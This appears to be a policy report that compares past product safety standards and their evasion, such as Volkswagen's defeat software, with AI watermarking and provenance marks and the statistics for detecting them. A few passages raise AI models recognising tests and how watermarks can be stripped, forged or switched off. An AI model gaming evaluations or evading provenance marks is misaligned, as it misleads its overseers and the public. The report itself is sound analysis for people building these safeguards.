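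Child poisoning deaths have risen recently, but the rise has more to do with drugs than with caps. Packaging standards can't protect children from drugs sold illegally in plastic bags. Safety+Health's *Poisoning deaths among young kids highest in nearly 50 years* reports that the CPSC counted 98 fatal poisonings of children under five in 2022, the most since 1976, and that 59 of them involved narcotics or hallucinogens. CPSC's *Unintentional Pediatric Poisoning Injuries and Fatalities* (2025) gives 97 deaths for 2022 and records a decrease in 2023.

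### Cigarettes that put themselves out

A cigarette dropped on a sofa can smolder for hours and then start a fire. Between 2004 and 2011, every American state began requiring cigarettes that tend to go out when nobody is smoking them. Manufacturers usually achieve this with two or three thin bands of less porous paper. In the test, ASTM E2187, a technician lights 40 cigarettes one at a time, lays each on filter paper and records whether it burns to the end. The brand passes if no more than ten burn their full length.

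By 2007, manufacturers were already phasing out cigarettes that did not meet the state laws, according to CPSC (2013). The laws' effect on fires is much less certain.

Early evaluations were encouraging. *Real Progress at Curbing Smoking Fires* (Occupational Health & Safety, 2013) reported that the National Fire Protection Association, which coordinated the campaign for the laws, credited the new cigarettes with a 30% fall in deaths from smoking-related fires between 2003 and 2011. The number of smokers fell by only 4% in the same period. Harvard researchers found that the Massachusetts law reduced the likelihood of accidental home fires from cigarettes by 28%, according to Medical Xpress (2014). *Association between fire-safe cigarette legislation and residential fire deaths* (Yau and Marshall, 2014) compared death rates before and after each state's law and found that deaths from all home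 fires were 19% lower afterwards.

The 19% fall in home fire deaths is suspiciously large. Smoking materials caused about 23% of these deaths in 2010, so the laws would have had to prevent around four-fifths of the deaths they could have affected. That would be remarkable, since the cigarettes are still allowed to burn to the end in a quarter of tests. Yau and Marshall adjusted for differences between states and in their populations, but fire deaths were already declining across the country. They acknowledge that smoke alarms, less flammable furniture and a decline in smoking could have contributed.

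Bonander, Jakobsson and Nilson (2017), in *Are fire safe cigarettes actually fire safe?*, tried to separate the effect of the laws from these trends. Because states acted in different years, they could use data from 1999 to 2014 to compare states that had a law with states that did not yet have one. They found no statistically significant effect on total fire deaths, deaths in home fires or the number of fires caused by cigarettes. Deaths from cigarette fires appeared to fall in some of their models, but the effect disappeared when they allowed for each state's existing trend or compared cigarette fires with other fires. Fire departments had not recorded a cause for 54% of fatal fires, so the study could have missed a modest benefit.

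Testing on filter paper may explain the disappointing result. Bonander and colleagues report that when several laboratories tried the new cigarettes on upholstery and furniture, they found little difference from ordinary ones. In 2010 the CPSC needed a replacement for the Pall Mall cigarette it used to test whether mattresses catch fire. Trade associations wanted a reduced-ignition cigarette, but the agency declined because this could weaken the mattress test, and it called the safety gains from the new cigarettes "uncertain," according to Occupational Health & Safety's *CPSC Proposes New Cigarette for Mattress Testing* (2010). The standard changed how cigarettes burn on filter paper and may have saved some lives, but it isn't a proven success like child-resistant packaging.

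### Banknotes and printer dots

Copiers and image software provide the closest precedents for built-in refusals and provenance marks. Many color copiers will not copy banknotes. In 2002 Markus Kuhn, a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge, found that some of them detected a pattern of five small rings printed on many countries' notes. A group of central banks also developed detection software for personal computers, and Adobe built it into Photoshop in 2003. If a user tries to open a scan of a protected note, Photoshop blocks it and explains why.

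Software companies adopted this check for banknotes voluntarily. The central banks keep the method secret, which makes it harder to evade but also prevents outsiders from properly measuring how often it misses a banknote or wrongly rejects another image. A determined counterfeiter can use an old version of Photoshop or a program without the check. The system is probably most useful against people who try to copy a note on impulse, and it rarely inconveniences anyone else because few people have a legitimate reason to print realistic money.

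Many color laser printers also mark each page with a grid of yellow dots that are nearly invisible to the naked eye and can encode the printer's serial number and the date and time. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, decoded the dots from one line of Xerox printers in 2005. Manufacturers appear to have added the dots by arrangement with governments worried about counterfeiting, not because a published law required them. Users had no say in the decision, and most didn't know the dots existed.

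The dots are hidden in ordinary products, and for years few people tried to remove them because few knew about them. Researchers who understood the patterns could defeat them, and in 2018 a team at the Technical University of Dresden released software that masks the code by adding extra dots. The dots also identify whistleblowers as readily as counterfeiters, so some people have a good reason to remove them. It is difficult to say how much either system has reduced counterfeiting, because central banks were improving the notes over the same years.

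### What made the difference

The successful standards measure something close to the harm. Flashes trigger seizures, so limiting flashes reduces the risk, and a child who can't open a bottle can't swallow its contents. By contrast, the fire-safety standard for cigarettes relies on a test on filter paper, which turned out to be a doubtful guide to whether a cigarette will set fire to a sofa.

Having few companies to regulate also helps. British broadcasters need licenses, and most of their advertisements pass through one clearing company. A handful of cigarette manufacturers could change nearly every cigarette in the United States, and smokers could avoid the new design only by rolling their own or buying smuggled ones.

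The tests take little work for the number of products they cover. Software can count the flashes in a commercial, and anyone with the right meter can repeat a loudness measurement. Testing a bottle with 200 small children takes more work, but the manufacturer can then sell millions of nearly identical bottles based on the result.

The cases differ most in who benefits from evading the standard. Hardly anyone wants a television program to cause seizures, and parents don't want their children to open bleach bottles. But advertisers want attention, and they appear to have kept testing the limits of the loudness rules. Counterfeiters want to copy money, so banknote detection was never likely to stop serious counterfeiters.

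By these criteria, labels and provenance marks should work best on content from people who aren't trying to deceive anyone, such as an advertiser using an AI image or a student sharing a picture that others might mistake for a photograph. A few large services make much of this content, and their users have little reason to remove a mark they may not notice. Someone making a fake video of a politician, like a counterfeiter, has a strong reason to find a tool that leaves no mark.

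## Which broadcast and product standards were evaded or ignored?

American television manufacturers put a parental control chip in every new set, as Congress required, but most parents never switched it on. Other technical requirements failed because people used devices the law didn't cover, companies declined to build the product, or the product performed well in tests but badly outside them.

### The V-chip

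Since January 1, 2000, every new television sold in the United States with a screen of 13 inches or more has had to contain a V-chip, which reads a rating sent with each program. Parents choose which ratings to block with the remote control and lock their choice with a password. *The V-Chip and TV Ratings* (Figliola, 2011) explains that the television industry devised the ratings itself. They combine an age category, such as TV-14, with letters for violence (V), sex (S), language (L) and suggestive dialogue (D).

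Eighteen months after the deadline, 40% of parents owned a set with a V-chip, but 53% of those owners didn't know they had one. Only 17% of owners, or 7% of all parents, used the V-chip, according to the Kaiser Family Foundation's *Few Parents Use V-Chip to Block TV Sex and Violence* (2001). Figliola puts later use at 15% of all parents, a figure apparently from Kaiser's 2004 survey.

*Parents’ Use of the V-Chip to Supervise Children’s Television Use* (Jordan and Woodard, 2003) describes an experiment in Philadelphia in which 110 families with children aged 7 to 10 received new televisions with a V-chip, which can block programs by rating. The researchers didn't reveal the purpose of the study. A year later, 77 families had never used the chip, 24 had tried it but did not have it on, and nine had it working. Over a third of the families said their television couldn't block programs by rating,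 although the researchers had told them that it could. Parents had to go through at least five menus to program the chip, and the menus disappeared if they were slow. Several families forgot to set the password at the end, so their choices had no effect.

Training helped a little. The researchers showed some of the mothers how to program the chip, and 36% of these families tried it, compared with 23% of the others. After a year it was on in the homes of 10% of the trained families and 6% of the rest, or about six families and three. Later, the researchers programmed the chip themselves in 28 homes and asked the families to leave it on for a month. The mothers' median satisfaction was 8 out of 10, and most said they would probably keep using it. A simpler chip might therefore have been much more popular, although about a third of the families who never tried it said they didn't need it.

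Even parents who learned to use the menus depended on the ratings. Researchers at the University of California, Santa Barbara, watched more than 1,000 hours of television in the system's first year and found that 79% of the shows containing violence had no V rating, according to the university's news release (Kurosaka, 1998). NBC did not use the content letters. The age categories were more accurate, so parents could block more by age than by content. Dale Kunkel, who led the study, later told the Senate that networks had an obvious reason to be lenient, because a stricter rating could lose them viewers (Kunkel, 2001).

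*Industry Television Ratings for Violence, Sex, and Substance Use* (2016) measured the content of 323 episodes from 17 shows. The ratings distinguished shows by their amount of sex and gory violence, but still not by their overall violence.

The FCC (2007) concluded that both the V-chip and the ratings were "of limited effectiveness" against violent content. In 2019 it told Congress it hadn't had time to determine whether the ratings were accurate, according to Broadcasting & Cable's *FCC Can't Say if TV Content Ratings Are Accurate*. In April 2026, more than 26 years after the chip became compulsory, the FCC (2026) was still asking whether the public knew it could block programs. The industry's ratings board received only 11 or 12 relevant messages from the public in 2025 (the FCC's notice gives both numbers). The National Association of Broadcasters' *Joint Comments re TV Ratings System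 and the Oversight Monitoring Board* (2026) argues that people understand the ratings well and use them widely. But so few messages could also mean that hardly anyone knows the board exists.

Nearly all televisions complied with the V-chip requirement, but few people used the chip. Similarly, every signatory to the EU code could offer a free detector that few people use.

### Copy bits and the broadcast flag

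The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 required digital music recorders to read and write copy bits, codes that indicate whether a recording is copyrighted and whether it is an original or a copy. A recorder could make any number of copies from an original but could not copy a copy. The rule was supposed to let people tape their own records while preventing an endless chain of perfect duplicates.

In the Audio Home Recording Act, Congress applied the copy-bit rule only to machines designed or marketed mainly for recording music, which left out computers. In 1998 the record companies sued Diamond Multimedia over the Rio, a pocket player that held about an hour of MP3 music and had no copy-bit system. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled in *Recording Industry Association of America v. Diamond Multimedia Systems Inc* (1999) that the Act did not cover the Rio because the player took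 its files from a computer's hard drive.

Adding the system to the Rio would have achieved nothing, because MP3 files generally carried no copy bits and the technical rules required recorders to treat music without them as an original. Anyone could therefore "launder" a recording, in the court's word, by passing it through a computer. The trial judge had worried that exempting computers would leave the Act with little effect, but the appeals judges replied that Congress seemed to have created the loophole on purpose. Another federal court later observed that computers had made the Act "more marginal than its proponents envisioned," as Frankfurt Kurnit's *I'm in Love with My Car* recounts.

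The broadcast flag was a code in a digital television signal that marked a program as protected. It also relied on devices to stop copying, so the FCC ordered in November 2003 that all digital receivers made from July 1, 2005, recognize the flag and prevent people from redistributing flagged programs. Film studios and broadcasters had argued that without protection, the most valuable programs would move to pay television. Opponents called the flag inadequate and the threat overstated.

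A court struck the rule down less than two months before the deadline, so nobody found out who was right. In *American Library Association v. Federal Communications Commission* (2005), the D.C. Circuit held that the FCC could regulate a television only while it was receiving a broadcast. The flag took effect afterwards, when someone tried to pass the program on. Congress had never given the FCC power over what devices did after reception, and the FCC had never claimed that power in seven decades.

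The case also showed how the flag rules could hinder legitimate users. Librarians at North Carolina State University were helping a professor put short clips from a Spanish-language talk show on a password-protected site for students taking a course remotely. The FCC didn't dispute that this was lawful, but the court found a substantial probability that the rules would have prevented it. A receiver that responds to a code does so regardless of why someone wants to share a clip.

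Signed metadata has a similar weakness, since it informs the public only if other companies' software preserves and displays it. California and China have addressed the legal problem by placing duties directly on platforms. The technical problem is harder, because a single program that drops the metadata can produce a copy without it, much as a single computer could remove a song's copy restrictions.

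### Microstamped pistols

In 2007 California's legislature required new models of semiautomatic pistol to stamp their make, model and serial number onto every cartridge case they fire. Manufacturers had to engrave the microscopic characters in at least two places inside the gun, and firing would press them into the case. Police who found a spent case could identify the gun without having it.

The rule was due to start in 2010, provided the state's Department of Justice certified that more than one manufacturer could use the technology free of patent restrictions. The department certified this in May 2013. But the certificate covered only patents, as the state's lawyers noted in court, and did not establish that anyone could make a compliant pistol.

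The National Shooting Sports Foundation, which represents the gun industry, sued on the basis of a maxim in California's Civil Code, "The law never requires impossibilities." It lost in the California Supreme Court in *National Shooting Sports Foundation, Inc. v. State of California* (2018). The judges assumed for the sake of argument that compliance was impossible, and no court in the case examined whether microstamping worked. They held that the maxim helps courts interpret a statute but does not allow them to strike one down. Justice Ming Chin agreed with the result but thought the majority went too far by also preventing courts from making exceptions for impossibility.

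Legal Planet's *California Supreme Court Rejects Ploy to Limit the Legislature’s Authority* (2018) welcomed the ruling as a defense of technology-forcing laws, which set requirements industry can't yet meet to make it develop the means. Such laws sometimes succeed. In 1970 Congress required cuts of about 90% in several car pollutants, well beyond what carmakers could then achieve. Regulators and Congress postponed some of the limits, but most new American cars had catalytic converters by the 1975 model year.

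The pistol manufacturers could avoid their requirement more easily than the carmakers could. California exempted pistols already on its list of approved handguns, so companies could keep selling old models and not introduce new ones. After the ruling, the foundation's general counsel told Government Technology that no new semiautomatic models would be marketed in the state for the time being. According to the industry, the list of approved handguns shrank by about half while California enforced the requirement.

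In 2023, California's SB 452 replaced the old requirement with a series of official decisions, which the California Department of Justice's *Senate Bill (SB) 452 Microstamping* sets out. In July 2025, the department found that microstamping with engraved firing pins was technically feasible. By July 1, 2027, it must decide whether the parts are available at reasonable prices, or whether buyers can readily find pistols that already have them. If it finds either, dealers will have to ensure that pistols made or delivered to them from January 1, 2028, are certified as microstamping-enabled. As of December 2026, the mandate has not taken effect.

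The evidence on microstamping remains thin. In August 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, told Congress that nobody had run a large independent blind study of it. NIST reviewed other people's studies and did none of its own. CAT Outdoors' *A Sharpening Stone Defeats the Tech California Wants on Every New Pistol*, from a gun site hostile to the rule, reports that NIST's letter cites legible codes after as many as 2,500 shots, but inconsistent results across guns and ammunition. A criminal can grind the code off with a sharpening stone or replace the firing pin. NIST's letter is compatible with California's finding, because a firing pin that can leave a readable code may still often fail to do so in practice.

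The "as far as technically feasible" clauses in the EU's AI Act and California's SB 942 are meant to avoid this kind of deadlock. They let a company that can't make a text watermark survive paraphrasing keep offering its chatbot and show the regulator that nothing better was available. Without such a clause, the company would have to withdraw the chatbot or break the law. The EU also gave existing AI systems only four extra months to comply with the marking duty, so companies can't rely on old models indefinitely the way the pistol makers did.

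A feasibility clause weakens the incentive to invent, because a company that discovers a more robust watermark may then have to use it. The regulator also may not know enough to contradict a company that says none exists. SB 452 is a reasonable compromise, since it requires a public body to decide by a fixed date whether the technology is ready. An AI law could do the same for each type of content, and require robust marks for images years before it required them for text.

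### Cigarettes and the smoking machine

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising, began measuring the tar and nicotine in cigarette smoke with a machine in 1967. The machine took a two-second, 35-millilitre puff once a minute until the cigarette had burned down to a set length. The FTC allowed companies to advertise figures obtained this way but set no maximum. From 2004, the EU limited tar to 10 milligrams per cigarette, measured by nearly the same method.

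Cigarette manufacturers could lower the machine's reading by making tiny holes around the filter, which let in air and diluted the smoke. If half of each puff came through the holes, the machine drew 17.5 millilitres of smoke and 17.5 of air. A smoker whose lips or fingers covered the holes got 35 millilitres of smoke from the same puff, twice as much. A 50-millilitre puff with the holes covered delivered nearly three times what the machine measured. Smokers often took bigger or more frequent puffs to get their usual dose of nicotine.

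Brown & Williamson advertised its Barclay cigarette as having 1 milligram of tar. The filter had air channels along the outside, which smokers' lips squeezed shut but the testing machine's holder left open. The FTC concluded in the early 1980s that, compared with other brands, the real figure was between 3 and 7 milligrams.

The FTC had acknowledged from the start that no machine could reproduce how people smoke. The figures were meant for comparing brands, which might have worked if smokers had smoked every brand the same way. But many smokers took a low number to mean a safer cigarette. A 2001 review by the US National Cancer Institute found no convincing evidence that changes in cigarette design had reduced disease. In 2006 a federal judge ruled that the major manufacturers had known smokers compensated for the weaker smoke and had deceived the public about "light" cigarettes. The FTC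 withdrew its guidance in 2008.

Unlike a missing label, a ventilated filter did not break any rule. Regulators could have caught the problem earlier by measuring what smokers absorbed, for instance by testing their saliva or blood for traces of nicotine. That would have been slower and more expensive than using a smoking machine, and the results would have varied from person to person.

### Volkswagen's test mode

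Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to detect the American emissions test, in which a car stands on rollers in a laboratory while a driver follows a published schedule of speeds. The software monitored the steering wheel, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. It used the full emissions controls when these matched a test and reduced them on the road.

The International Council on Clean Transportation, the non-profit group whose road tests exposed this, had expected to find that American diesels were clean. It commissioned West Virginia University to drive three cars around California with portable measuring equipment. In results published in 2014, a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit. Both Volkswagens had passed emissions tests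 in the California regulator's laboratory, so worn or faulty parts were an unlikely explanation.

For more than a year, Volkswagen blamed technical problems for its diesel cars' high emissions on the road. In September 2015, after regulators threatened not to approve its 2016 diesels, it admitted using software to cheat emissions tests. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

The EU was already developing an on-road test, and the scandal added urgency. Since September 2017, new car models have had to pass a 90-to-120-minute drive on public roads in towns, in the country and on motorways, as well as the laboratory test. Traffic, hills and weather make each drive different, so software can't match it to a fixed schedule.

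The same variation makes the results less precise. Diesel cars could emit 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre in the laboratory, but the EU at first allowed 2.1 times as much on the road, or 168 milligrams. It cut the multiple to 1.43, or about 114 milligrams, for new models from January 2020. The margin partly allowed for measurement error and partly gave manufacturers the time they needed. Even the 168-milligram limit was far stricter in practice than the laboratory test alone, since a car with the Jetta's emissions would have exceeded it many times over.

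A secret or unpredictable test is a good defense against software like Volkswagen's, which an engineer had to write in advance. It may be less effective against AI models, some of which can recognize a test without being programmed to.

### Five kinds of failure

Televisions contained the V-chip, ventilated cigarettes had low tar readings and Volkswagen's diesels passed in the laboratory. More inspections of the same kind would have found nothing wrong. A survey of parents, research on smokers and emissions tests on public roads revealed the failures.

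| Failure | Case | How it happened | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unused | V-chip | Few parents switched it on, and many violent shows lacked the code | Simpler controls, and outsiders checking the ratings |
| Bypassed by non-compliant devices | Copy bits; potentially the broadcast flag | Computers handled music without the codes | Legal duties on every important type of device |
| Premature | Microstamping | The state certified patents, not performance, and companies kept selling old models | An official finding of readiness, and an end date for old models |
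| Gamed by product design | Ventilated cigarettes | Filter holes diluted the machine's puffs more than the smoker's | Measuring what people absorb |
| Gamed by recognition of the test | Volkswagen | Software turned on full emissions controls only in the laboratory | Unpredictable tests in ordinary use |

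## How is a mark detected, and how certain is the result?

Software can check signed metadata and give a definite answer, because a cryptographic signature is either valid or invalid. A watermark detector can only estimate how likely it is that a watermark is present. Its operator has to choose a threshold and accept some errors, and even a very low error rate produces many mistakes if people check enough content.

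### Signed metadata

The leading standard for signed metadata comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that calls its records Content Credentials. OpenAI began adding them to images in 2024, according to its *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). Some cameras and photo editors also use them.

When an image generator makes a picture, its software writes several statements about the file, such as which AI system created it and when. It then runs the picture's data through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. Changing one pixel changes the hash completely, and the function's design makes it impractical to find a different picture with the same hash. The software records this hash as another statement.

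Next, the software hashes each statement, lists the hashes in a document called the claim, and signs the claim with the company's private key. Because one of the statements contains the picture's hash, the signature also covers the picture. The software then adds the statements, the claim and the signature to the file, along with a certificate in which a recognized authority confirms who owns the key.

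Anyone can check the result without the private key. The checking software uses the public key in the certificate to verify the signature, and confirms that the certificate comes from an authority it trusts. It then recalculates the hashes of the statements and of the picture, leaving out the part of the file that holds the credential. If someone has altered the picture or a statement, the hashes no longer match the recorded ones. An editing program that supports the standard can add a new signed record that refers to the old one, which gives the file a history of its edits.

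A valid signature proves that the key holder signed these statements about this exact file, but not that the statements are true or that the picture shows a real event. For example, a camera can issue a valid credential for a photograph of a fake picture on a screen. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* explains that a mark can also appear on material that came from somewhere else, because people use Claude to convert files.

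A missing credential is weak evidence of anything, because metadata is so easily lost.

### Counting green words

Free-form text has to carry its mark in the choice of words. Newer systems have improved on the method in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023), but its statistics are the easiest to follow.

A language model writes one token at a time, choosing from a vocabulary of 50,000 or more. Before each choice, the watermarking software combines a secret key with the preceding token to divide the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list. It then raises the model's score for every green token by a fixed amount, δ. If δ is 2, the odds of a green token relative to a red one rise by a factor of e², about 7.4. If the model was equally likely to write "overcast" or "grey" and only "overcast" is green, it will now choose "overcast" 88%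 of the time. The lists change with every token, so "overcast" may well be red in the next sentence, and readers don't notice the watermark.

The detector needs the key but not the model. It reconstructs the lists for each token in a passage and counts how many tokens are green. Someone who doesn't know the lists will use green tokens about as often as chance predicts. The detector measures the surplus with this formula:

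z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

G is the number of green tokens, T is the total number of tokens, and γ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. The fraction divides the surplus of green tokens by the standard deviation, which is the typical size of a chance fluctuation.

In a passage of 200 tokens with half the vocabulary on the green list, an ordinary writer would use about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of 7.07. A detector that flags text only when z exceeds 4 would flag this passage if it had at least 129 green tokens. Unmarked text has about a 3 in 100,000 chance of reaching that count. Kirchenbauer and colleagues generated about 500 marked passages of this length with a small model and a δ of 2. The passages averaged 159.5 green tokens, and the detector caught 98.4% of them.

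The formula treats each token as a separate coin toss, but tokens in real writing aren't fully independent. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", an article that repeats the name 30 times gets 30 green tokens from one chance result. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest counting repeated phrases only once. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) points out that the z-test also flags more unmarked text in practice than the formula predicts. A company should therefore confirm its false positive rate on a large sample of human writing.

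### When most flags are wrong

Even with a false-positive rate of 3 in 100,000, a detector that checked a billion human texts would wrongly flag about 30,000 of them. The chance that a particular flag is correct also depends on how common marked text is. Suppose a detector checks a million texts, 1,000 of which are marked, and catches 90% of the marked ones.

| False positive rate | Marked texts flagged | Unmarked texts flagged | Share of flags that are right |
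|---|---|---|---|
| 3 in 100,000 | 900 | 30 | 97% |
| 1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |

Here, a false positive rate of 1% makes 11 out of 12 flags wrong. If half the texts were marked, about 99% of the same detector's flags would be right. A flag is therefore much more useful to an editor who already has good reason to suspect an article than to a social network that scans every post. A detector on either row of the table might satisfy the EU code.

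### SynthID-Text

The green list method also changes how often a model uses each word. Suppose a model would choose "grey" 90% of the time and "overcast" 10%. With a δ of 2, it chooses "grey" 98.5% of the time when only "grey" is green, 55% when only "overcast" is green, and 90% when both have the same color. Over many sentences this averages 83%, so "overcast" appears more often than it would without the watermark.

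Google's SynthID-Text can avoid this by holding a tournament among possible next tokens, as *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes. The software combines a secret key with the preceding four tokens and uses the result to give every token in the vocabulary a score of 0 or 1. It then draws two candidates from the model's probabilities, possibly the same token twice, and keeps the one with the higher score, breaking ties at random.

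If "grey" scores 1 and "overcast" scores 0, "grey" wins unless both draws are "overcast," so it has a 99% chance of winning. If the scores are reversed, "grey" wins only when both draws are "grey," which happens 81% of the time. When the scores are equal, the chance stays at 90%. Averaged over many sentences, "grey" appears exactly 90% of the time, as it would without a watermark.

The real tournament has several rounds, each with its own scores. Three rounds reduce eight candidates to one. Google's researchers generally used 30 rounds, which would require more than a billion candidates. Software can calculate the resulting probabilities without drawing every candidate. Detection software averages the scores of the words in a passage. The average should be close to 0.5 for unmarked text and higher for marked text.

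In a live test with about 20 million responses from Google's Gemini chatbot, Dathathri and colleagues found no significant difference in how often users gave marked and unmarked answers a thumbs-up. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) tested the watermark's open-source version on two open-weight models in *Watermarks Without Verification* and found that it changed the quality of prose no more than rerunning the model with a different random seed did.

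Preserving the model's word frequencies limits the strength of the signal. With the false positive rate set at 1%, Nemecek and colleagues detected 39% of marked passages of 200 tokens, and 56% to 59% of passages of 400. They used the simplest form of detector, and companies may do better with their own systems. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that OpenAI's text watermark is detectable in about 80% of 200-token passages at a target false positive rate of 1%. If one text in 1,000 were marked, about 7% of flagged texts would actually be marked at the 80% detection rate, and about 4% at the 39% rate. A stricter threshold would make flags more trustworthy but miss more marked text.

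### Short and predictable text

Suppose 60% of the tokens in a marked text are green. Then z is 2.8 for 200 tokens, 4 for 400 and 5.7 for 800. It rises because the surplus of green tokens grows in proportion to the length, while chance fluctuations grow only with its square root. A 12-token message can't exceed a z of 3.5 even if every token is green, which helps explain why the EU code exempts free-form text below 200 tokens.

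Predictable text is hard to mark at any length. After "Barack", a model may give "Obama" a probability of 99.9%. If "Obama" is red and every alternative is green, a δ of 2 lowers that probability only to 99.3%. A stronger watermark could force a different word, but that would make the sentence wrong. *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives a similar example, in which only "Mathematica" can correctly follow "Isaac Newton's *Principia*".

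Computer code has many such points. Nemecek and colleagues compared marked and unmarked solutions to 364 programming problems. A marked solution scored higher than an unmarked one in only 55% to 57% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. Between 25% and 31% of the solutions were identical, character for character, with and without the watermark, so no detector could tell them apart.

The problem may get worse as models improve. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger, more advanced models tend to be more certain of the next word, which leaves less room for a watermark.

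### Images and sound

A picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels has more than three million color values, and software can change many of them slightly without anyone noticing. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's SynthID watermark for images, which uses two neural networks. An encoder makes small changes to the finished picture, and a decoder checks whether they are present. This works with pictures from any generator. The watermark can also carry a short message, which Google adapts to the model or service. By October 2025 Google had marked more than ten billion images and video frames.

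Other methods add the watermark while the model is making the picture. *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) surveys them. Many image generators start with random noise and gradually turn it into a picture. A secret key can determine a pattern in that initial noise, such as a set of rings. To check a picture, the detector runs the process approximately in reverse and looks for the pattern in the noise it recovers.

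Audio watermarks generally use an encoder and a decoder. The encoder changes the sound slightly, in a pattern that people can't hear, often because louder sounds at nearby frequencies cover it. The decoder then detects that pattern.

A neural network like SynthID's decoder has no simple formula for its false positive rate, so developers have to measure it on unmarked content. That takes a lot of content if the rate is very low. If a detector flagged none of three million unmarked photographs, its developers could be 95% confident that it would wrongly flag fewer than one in a million similar ones. Gowal and colleagues compared image watermarks at a false positive rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the usual rate in tests of text watermarks.

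### What companies use

By late 2026, three of the largest AI companies were marking text as well as other content.

| Company | Text watermark | Marks on other content | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | SynthID-Text in Gemini since 2024 | SynthID in images and video | Anyone, for images |
| OpenAI | textGrain, for EU users and API customers who choose it | SynthID in images and audio, and C2PA metadata | Anyone, for images, audio and PDFs; researchers first for text |
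| Anthropic | A version of SynthID-Text, worldwide | C2PA metadata in supported files | Anyone, for metadata; approved organizations for text |

OpenAI added SynthID to its images in May 2026 through a partnership with Google, and to audio in July. In October it began watermarking text in ChatGPT and Codex for users in the EU, so a ChatGPT user in Paris may receive marked text when one in New York does not. Businesses using the company's programming interface (API) can turn on the text watermark anywhere in the world (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users*).

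Anthropic first watermarked text from models released after August 2, 2026. It said it did this worldwide because it had no lasting way to restrict the watermark to one region. It has since extended the watermark to older models. For six of them, Anthropic warns that the mark may be unreliable if a developer changes the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words.

### Public and secret detectors

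C2PA uses one key to sign and another to check, so publishing the checking key doesn't help a forger. Most watermarks use the same secret key to embed the mark and to detect it. If Google published the key for SynthID-Text, a journalist could check a document without sending it to Google. But someone else could use the key to see which words carry the signal, then replace them or write a text that falsely appears to come from Gemini.

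Keeping the key secret makes these attacks harder but leaves the company to choose the threshold and decide who may use the detector. If an employer relies on a detector's verdict to accuse an employee of using Claude to write a report, the employee can't repeat the test independently or find out how close the score was to the threshold. Nemecek and colleagues object that no company has published how it calibrates its text detector, and that the public tools give a verdict without the score.

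Researchers have designed watermarks that anyone can detect with a public key but only the AI company can create. These would protect against forgery better than against removal, because an attacker could still edit a text repeatedly until the detector stopped flagging it. A company that runs the detector itself can limit the number of attempts.

For now, companies let the public use detectors for images but restrict those for text. OpenAI lets anyone upload an image, audio file or PDF to be checked. For text, OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes watermarking and detection as early technologies with significant limitations and explains why researchers get access first. The caution is reasonable given how often a flag could be wrong. But outside researchers need the scores and error rates as well as the verdicts, or they can't tell whether the detector is good enough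 for others to use.

### When the detector finds nothing

A negative result means only that one detector found no mark of the kind it can recognize. The text may come from a model with a different watermark or none, it may be too short for detection, or someone may have rewritten it. OpenAI's public tool gives no conclusion about a picture's origin when it finds no signal.

A negative result can be weak evidence that a passage is unmarked. Suppose half of a set of 200-token passages carry a certain watermark, and the detector catches 39% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. A passage that tests negative still has a 38% chance of being marked, down from 50% before the test. If the detector caught 80%, as OpenAI's does, that chance would be 17%.

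Detection is even harder for outsiders without the key. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) tried to find Claude's watermark only by sending the model requests. The test asked the model to repeat a phrase ending in a series of digits and then choose one of four words. Since the watermark depends on the preceding tokens, each series of digits should bias the choice in its own consistent direction. A published version of the test found no watermark in ten attempts on Claude Fable 5.1, although Anthropic lists that model as marked.

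An experiment on an open model showed one way this could happen. SynthID-Text doesn't mark a token choice when the same sequence of preceding tokens has appeared before. If the software counts the user's request as earlier text, copying the digits from the request switches off the watermark where the test measures it, while the rest of the text remains marked.

Desyatirikov then changed the test so that Claude had to assemble the number itself. The share of answers with Fable's favorite word varied by 57 percentage points depending on the last digit, compared with 7 and 12 points for two Claude models that were not yet marked. But Fable refused many of the requests, more often for some digits than others, so the result was inconclusive under the rules set in advance. An open model without a watermark also varied by 59 points on a similar test.

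Anthropic later marked the two comparison models, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 5 then showed nearly the same pattern as Fable, but Haiku 4.5 still showed almost nothing. A watermark is the most likely explanation for the pattern, but only Anthropic's detector could confirm that the text carries one. A regulator who relied on the original test might have wrongly accused the company of not marking its text.

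### What a positive result means

A detected watermark shows that a model probably chose many of the words, not that it wrote the text. Anthropic says its watermark can't distinguish something Claude wrote from something Claude heavily edited. Translations are marked too, because Claude chooses every word. If a novelist wrote a book in Portuguese and had Claude translate it, the English text would be marked even though the story and characters were the novelist's. Proofreading usually adds too few of the model's own words for the watermark to be detected.

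### Detectors that need no mark

Companies such as Pangram sell detectors that look for typical features of AI writing, including words and sentence patterns that models use often. These detectors don't need a key or the model developer's cooperation, so they can examine text from models that don't mark their output. The EU code calls this forensic detection.

A watermark detector wrongly flags human writing mostly when the text happens to match a secret pattern, which is about equally unlikely for most writers. A mark-free detector is more likely to flag people whose style resembles a model's. Dathathri and colleagues note that mark-free detectors perform poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text and may wrongly flag non-native speakers more often. These detectors also need regular retraining, because the differences between human and AI writing may shrink as models improve.

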